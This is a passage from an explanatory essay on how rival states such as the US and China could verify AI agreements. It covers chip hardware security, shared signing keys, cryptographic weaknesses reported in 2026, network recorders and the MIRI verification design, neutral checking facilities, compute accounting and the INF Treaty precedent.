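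Ilhan and colleagues considered attacks at each stage from design through manufacturing and concluded that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of defense, with the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral third parties would carry out verification, and companies would share data with them in ways that protect trade secrets.

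Focusing on the most critical chips makes the costs more realistic. A Verifier might be able to image many samples of a small chip that holds signing keys, even if it couldn't do the same for every type of GPU. It is less clear who could be a neutral verifier, since an organization with access to both Nvidia and Huawei would be an obvious target for US and Chinese intelligence services. Layered defenses also give less protection if one government can compromise several layers. Baker and colleagues warn that in an AI agreement the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user might all work together on government orders, a situation computer security researchers rarely plan for.

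### Sharing the keys

Rival states could share keys more easily than factories. Secure boot lets a chip start only with system software signed by an approved party, normally the vendor. Baker and colleagues suggest it may be possible to revoke the vendor's key and give the Verifier the power to approve software. The vendor could then no longer slip in a malicious update, even if its government ordered it to.

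But the Prover would now have to trust the Verifier, who could approve firmware that steals AI models or refuse to approve an urgent security fix. Baker and colleagues see a similar danger in features that let an outside party shut chips down. One remedy they mention is requiring approval from several parties, and this could apply to firmware too.

In a threshold signature scheme, *n* parties hold shares of a key, and any *k* of them can sign together. If two states hold one share each and both must sign (*k* = *n* = 2), neither can approve firmware alone, but either can block a fix. Adding a neutral body with a third share (*k* = 2, *n* = 3) prevents either state from blocking a fix alone, but it also lets a state approve firmware over the other's objections if it wins over the neutral body.

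States could also stop relying on a single root certificate. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data center hardware, describes devices that have several certificate owners, each with its own root key. Two states could each certify the same chip, ideally with inspectors from both present when the chip created its key. Neither would then need to accept a certificate from the vendor. The certificates for Nvidia's external root-of-trust chips, which are separate from the GPU, currently all lead back to an Nvidia root, and Nvidia (2026) says it does not support alternatives.

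The expected measurements would also need a new source. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover and Verifier could produce them together by simulating a correct start-up on a system that keeps the Prover's code secret.

All these arrangements assume that the chip matches its published design. A chip with a hidden circuit could keep accepting a revoked key, or sign a false report with a key that both states had certified. Shared keys therefore protect well against a vendor that comes under pressure after selling the chips, but poorly against one that built a backdoor into them.

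### Are the signatures themselves safe?

Everything so far assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the key. Harack and colleagues describe the cryptography behind the internet as "profoundly reliable" and treat modern cryptography as one reason AI agreements may be easier to verify than earlier arms control agreements. AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography in late 2026, so the assumption that signatures can't be forged needs re-examining.

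Current attestation mostly uses ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. Nvidia's revocation service for Hopper chips signs its responses using ECDSA with the 384-bit curve P-384. An example on the wiki of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows the same scheme in the certificate for the expected measurements of Nvidia network cards. Nvidia's device keys very probably use it too. Intel and AMD processors also sign their attestation reports with ECDSA, although AMD's root certificates use 4096-bit RSA, an older scheme based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

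Some of the 2026 results concern much shorter RSA keys. In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA number, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. In November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. These results are not evidence against ECDSA, which depends on a different mathematical problem. They don't show that 4096-bit RSA is in danger either, because factoring gets much harder as numbers get longer.

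In December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not extend to the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

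The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the companies named no algorithm and did not say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves. The US National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The companies and the government urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards, which are meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves. That advice suggests that the flaws affect at least one of those two, but this is only an inference, and no practical attack on P-384 appears to be public.

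If ECDSA turned out to be weak, the damage to attestation could be worse than from a stolen device key. A root certificate includes a public key that anyone can read, and someone who could calculate the matching private key could certify any number of imaginary chips without access to a real one. The commitments described earlier are probably safer because they use hash functions. One of the post-quantum standards also builds its signatures from hash functions, and the companies said that those standards were sound.

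Replacing a signature scheme is also harder in chips than in software. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. But as Baker and colleagues note, manufacturers often burn a chip's first start-up code permanently into the hardware. If that code accepts only ECDSA signatures, no update can change it. Ansari describes a proposal for on-chip licensing that would have this problem on a larger scale, since it would put ECDSA circuits and permanent public keys in thousands of small blocks across each AI chip.

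Harack and colleagues expected that verification systems would have to adopt post-quantum algorithms, and that this would take little extra computing. They also suggest making commitments with several hash functions, so that a cheat would have to break them all. New chips could do the same with signatures by using ECDSA together with a post-quantum scheme, which would be wiser than relying on a new scheme alone. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was using HAWK at the time.

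Who knows about the weaknesses also matters to rival states, because a government able to exploit them could forge reports from either vendor's chips without the vendor's help. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it about what to disclose, and restricted access to the details. A Chinese Verifier would have to consider that the United States might be able to forge attestations that still looked sound to everyone else. The United States would have the same worry if a Chinese laboratory found the weaknesses too, and the two companies noted that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

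## Can chips already in use be verified in a way rivals would accept?

Rival states could probably verify chips already in data centers by recording the data that flows in and out, provided they let each other's inspectors into the buildings. Nobody has built a complete system for this yet, and military AI would be much harder to cover.

Millions of AI chips are already in use, and nobody can add new circuits to them. Replacing them with new designs would take years, and many older chips lack confidential computing. An agreement could start with the newest chips, but a Prover could then do banned work on the old ones.

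Harack and colleagues think off-chip devices could avoid much of this delay. They estimate that, with focused work, engineers might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months. The devices would have one narrow job, so they could use the simpler chips that rival states could inspect or make together. Harack and colleagues estimate that a working system would take longer, about a year for a crash program covering a few key data centers and one to three years for broader coverage. The difficulty and cost at scale remain unknown.

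### Recording the traffic

Suppose two states agree not to train AI models on certain dangerous biological data. Inspectors from both sides check the Prover's data center, including its cables. They then install recording devices on the network links around each pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together.

As data passes through, the device saves a full copy for the Prover and sends the Verifier only a cryptographic commitment. Later, the Prover sends the encrypted data to the neutral, mutually verified data center, where computers check it against the commitments. Programs that both sides have approved then search it for the banned material. Both states learn the result, and the facility deletes the data.

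Only the neutral facility needs confidential computing, so the Prover's own chips can be any age. The programs also examine the training data itself, which is much better evidence than power use or heat.

The recording device could still produce false records. If the states can't agree on a device they both trust, Harack and colleagues suggest installing two or three from different suppliers and comparing their commitments. Only the Prover's device would keep the readable data.

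### What the recordings could miss

The recordings are useful only if all the data goes through the recorded links. A hidden radio transmitter could send results out another way, and Harack and colleagues warn that transmitters, and the drones that might carry them in, keep getting smaller. Inspectors would have to show that no such device was anywhere in the building, which is much harder than checking the equipment they know about.

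A Prover could also hide data in permitted traffic. For example, it could put part of a secret message in the last digits of a timestamp or a calculated number, which normally look like noise. The commitment would be correct, but the Verifier would not know what the message meant.

Chips within a pod exchange too much data to record in full. Harack and colleagues would record only what enters and leaves the pod, so the Verifier has to infer what happened inside. Baker and colleagues suggest recording random samples of the internal traffic, but note that the chips may encrypt it, especially when they use confidential computing. One solution is to use a separate encryption key for each job, which the Prover could later reveal in the neutral facility without exposing the chips' permanent keys.

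Repairs are a more ordinary problem, since someone could install something else each time a chip is replaced. An inspector could watch every repair, but nobody has worked out how much this would slow down a large data center.

The scheme also can't fully verify work that uses the internet. A model that browses websites or uses external software can send and receive data through those tools. This is a serious gap, because AI agents now do much of their work this way.

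### The MIRI design

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Naci Cankaya proposes answers to some of these problems. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, and published the design as a working draft, asking experts to point out its mistakes.

The design also uses network recorders and commitments, but it puts the checking facility inside the Prover's data center, so confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party each supply computers they trust. All three sets of computers receive the same data and run the same checks, and a result leaves the facility only if all three sets produce it.

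No digital chip has to be trusted by both sides. When the Verifier's recorder sends a commitment through an optical fiber, a splitter gives the Prover an identical copy of the signal. The Prover recalculates the commitment and confirms that the recorder sent nothing else. The splitter is just fused glass, which inspectors can check under a microscope. Cankaya prefers this to a jointly trusted processor because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

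To catch hidden data, the checking computers repeat a random sample of the Prover's computations and compare the results. If 3,000 samples all match, the Verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. The required sample doesn't grow with the number of records, which helps keep costs down. Cankaya's target is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

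Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya reports simulating the original order of additions for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the software is not yet efficient. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a method that tolerates some mismatch. The method measures how well a permitted computation predicts each piece of output, and treats the unpredictable remainder as an upper limit on the information a Prover could have smuggled out.

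Cankaya doesn't expect to eliminate hidden transmissions either, and aims to keep them below kilobits per second by shielding equipment and jamming signals. At one kilobit per second, a Prover could smuggle out about 11 megabytes a day. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the Prover could send nearly two million words of text every day. The limit would therefore do much more to stop a Prover from removing a secretly trained model than from using one inside the data center and sending out its answers.

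So far, engineers have tested only parts of such a system. Researchers at Rice University built NetWarden, which uses a programmable switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing. Cankaya wants a version with its logic fixed in hardware, which nobody has built. The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments on wiping a machine's memory in a way that outsiders can check. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway that would combine recording with the removal of hidden signals. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

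Another test could help inspectors track older chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identified individual GPUs by their hardware characteristics instead of secret keys, which an owner might extract. They correctly recognized up to 100% of the GPUs, but only in small-scale experiments.

None of this would reveal a data center the Verifier didn't know about. A reader raised that objection in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a discussion of the MIRI design, and argued that states would at least need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed this was very important but left it out of the design, calling it more a political problem than a technical one.

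### The flexHEG enclosure

A flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would put the safeguards much closer to the chip. James Petrie and colleagues described the design in a 2024 interim report. A guarantee processor like the one discussed earlier would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and could, for example, encrypt a model's weights before they leave the enclosure. The AI chip doesn't have to be trustworthy, so the enclosure could also work with older GPUs.

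A flexHEG could block a banned computation before it happened, whereas the network recorders collect evidence for a later check. It might also need fewer guards, since its designers hope to make the enclosure strong enough to work without outside monitoring. But Cankaya thinks nobody will soon be able to guarantee this against a highly capable state, and so relies on guards, cameras and inspections. Network recorders seem the more realistic retrofit for the next few years, because tamper-resistant enclosures are hard to build for hot, failure-prone AI chips.

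### Who would host the checks?

Each state would prefer the checking facility on its own territory, because the host can monitor who enters and what signals leave, and could seize the building by force. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest putting it in a neutral country, with both sides controlling access. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory in an emergency. Building several facilities in different countries would prevent one host from threatening to shut down the whole system.

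They think construction of the neutral facility could start immediately, but they say it would face security problems with no publicly known robust solution. This is a major weakness in the plan, because both of their routes to verifying data centers depend on the facility.

Cankaya proposes putting the checks in the Prover's building, which avoids moving secrets abroad. But the Verifier's secret tests would then be on the Prover's territory, where the Prover could seize them. The Prover would also have to protect every checking room from leaks to the Verifier. Cankaya notes that even a few leaked bits could matter, since the Verifier's own programmable computers would be handling model weights and customer data.

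### What each side keeps if one leaves

Under the basic recording scheme, a Prover who leaves the agreement keeps its chips, models and data. The Verifier keeps the old commitments and results but can no longer check anything new. The Prover therefore loses little by leaving, which makes the agreement easier to sign but also to abandon.

States could discourage each other from leaving an agreement by moving some of their chips to neutral countries, where a state that left might lose them. Harack and colleagues suggest moving the chips gradually and in step, so that neither state takes a large risk first. States could also give the Verifier control of licenses that the Prover's chips need to run at full speed. This would strongly deter the Prover from leaving, but it would also let the Verifier disable the chips during an unrelated dispute.

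A narrower method locks each new model with two encryption keys, one from each state. The Prover can't use the model until the model passes the checks and the Verifier releases its key. If the agreement collapses before then, the Prover keeps its chips but loses that model and has to train it again.

### Military secrecy

Harack and colleagues propose putting small data centers in ordinary shipping containers so that armed forces can keep the locations of their AI chips secret. Both states would inspect a container at a shared facility, and the Prover would then move it to a secret location. The container would keep sending evidence that nobody had opened it, through a network that hid its location.

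The timing of the container's sensor readings could still reveal its location if a Verifier set off electromagnetic pulses or small earthquakes in several places. Shielding and less precise sensors would help, but Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative. Broken chips would also have to stay broken unless the container was brought back for another inspection.

One compromise is to allow the containers to run only finished models, and to require states to train models in large data centers at known locations. This would suit states that worry more about a rival's next model than about how it uses its current ones.

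### How much certainty is enough?

No arms control agreement has offered perfect certainty. Harack and colleagues say that if a perfect verification system covers 80% of a rival's computing hardware, how worried the Verifier should be depends on the purpose of the agreement.

Verifying 80% of chips would be far too little for a ban on large training runs. Suppose a state has a million chips similar to Nvidia's H100, running at 40% of their maximum speed. In about two weeks, the unverified 200,000 could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models.

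*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, a way to set the requirement. The data center records what its chips do, the Verifier checks the records, and the state then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. In an example with a million chips, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 0.8% of the year's total. To rule out even one such run, the state would have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours. Better algorithms would make this harder, because a dangerous model would then need fewer operations.

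A lower standard might be enough for other rules. For instance, if an agreement required safety tests on models that millions of people use, a small amount of hidden computing would matter less.

### Who checks the checking code?

The Prover has to let the Verifier's programs examine its most valuable secrets. Both sides can read the main code in advance, but the Verifier will want to hide some of the tests so that the Prover can't train a model to pass them. The Verifier could then use a hidden test for another purpose, such as finding out whether a military model knows about a certain weapon while claiming to look for banned biological knowledge.

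Releasing only a pass or fail limits the leak to one bit per test, but a Verifier who ran thousands of tests could still learn a lot. Deliberate errors can also leak information. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

Harack and colleagues suggest that researchers could develop open evaluations that both states trusted, and use them to check whether the secret evaluations did what their authors claimed. This would make cheating harder, but the states would still have to decide whether the open evaluations were good enough.

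If the programs gave an unclear answer, human assessors could examine the data inside the neutral facility and report only yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, the most extreme version would require them to live and work in isolation for years afterward, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

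### The precedent of the INF Treaty

The best precedent for such intrusive checks is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. According to Harack and colleagues, earlier agreements on nuclear weapons had relied on each side's own means of observation, such as satellites. The INF Treaty let inspectors into some of the most secret military sites in the world.

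Verifying the INF Treaty was difficult partly because a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, closely resembled a permitted one, the SS-25. American inspectors stationed outside the factory at Votkinsk could use an X-ray system to check departing missiles without learning everything about their design. Harack and colleagues conclude that careful rules can make inspections acceptable even to bitter rivals, and that the technology has to be ready early, since work on the INF verification equipment began years before the treaty.

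The comparison with INF inspections is strongest for inspecting buildings and hardware, and much weaker for checking what the chips compute. A missile is large and has one purpose, whereas a chip can switch from permitted to banned work in seconds, and a Prover can copy a finished model as easily as any other file. INF inspectors also had to account for thousands of missiles, while inspectors of AI chips would have to account for millions.

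The two superpowers also gave up less under the INF Treaty than an AI agreement might require, because they kept other nuclear missiles that could reach many of the same targets. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. Good verification did not make the treaty permanent. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

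Governments did much of the preparation for nuclear verification, but the AI designs described here are researchers' proposals, not official US or Chinese positions. In 2023, both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, a general statement that sets up no inspections. After a 2024 meeting in Venice, scientists from China and the West, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, called for work on verification, but they did not speak for their governments.

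### The skeptics' case

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe gave a more general reason for doubt in their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*. They argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is deeply integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need detailed access to detect cheating when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widespread, that access will also reveal many unrelated secrets. AI has both problems, since the same chips can run a chatbot, design a drug or plan a military operation.

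Harack and colleagues reply that Vaynman and Volpe did not consider technologies that check data without revealing it. The reply is strong in principle, because a program that examines every detail and releases only a verdict would allow detailed access without detailed disclosure. But this approach depends on a secure checking facility that nobody has built, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

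The reply is also much stronger for civilian data centers than for weapons. Inspectors would still have to examine the hardware before anyone could trust the programs, and almost any detail of a weapon's design might help an enemy defeat it. Harack and colleagues largely concede this, and their low rating for weapons agreements reflects it.
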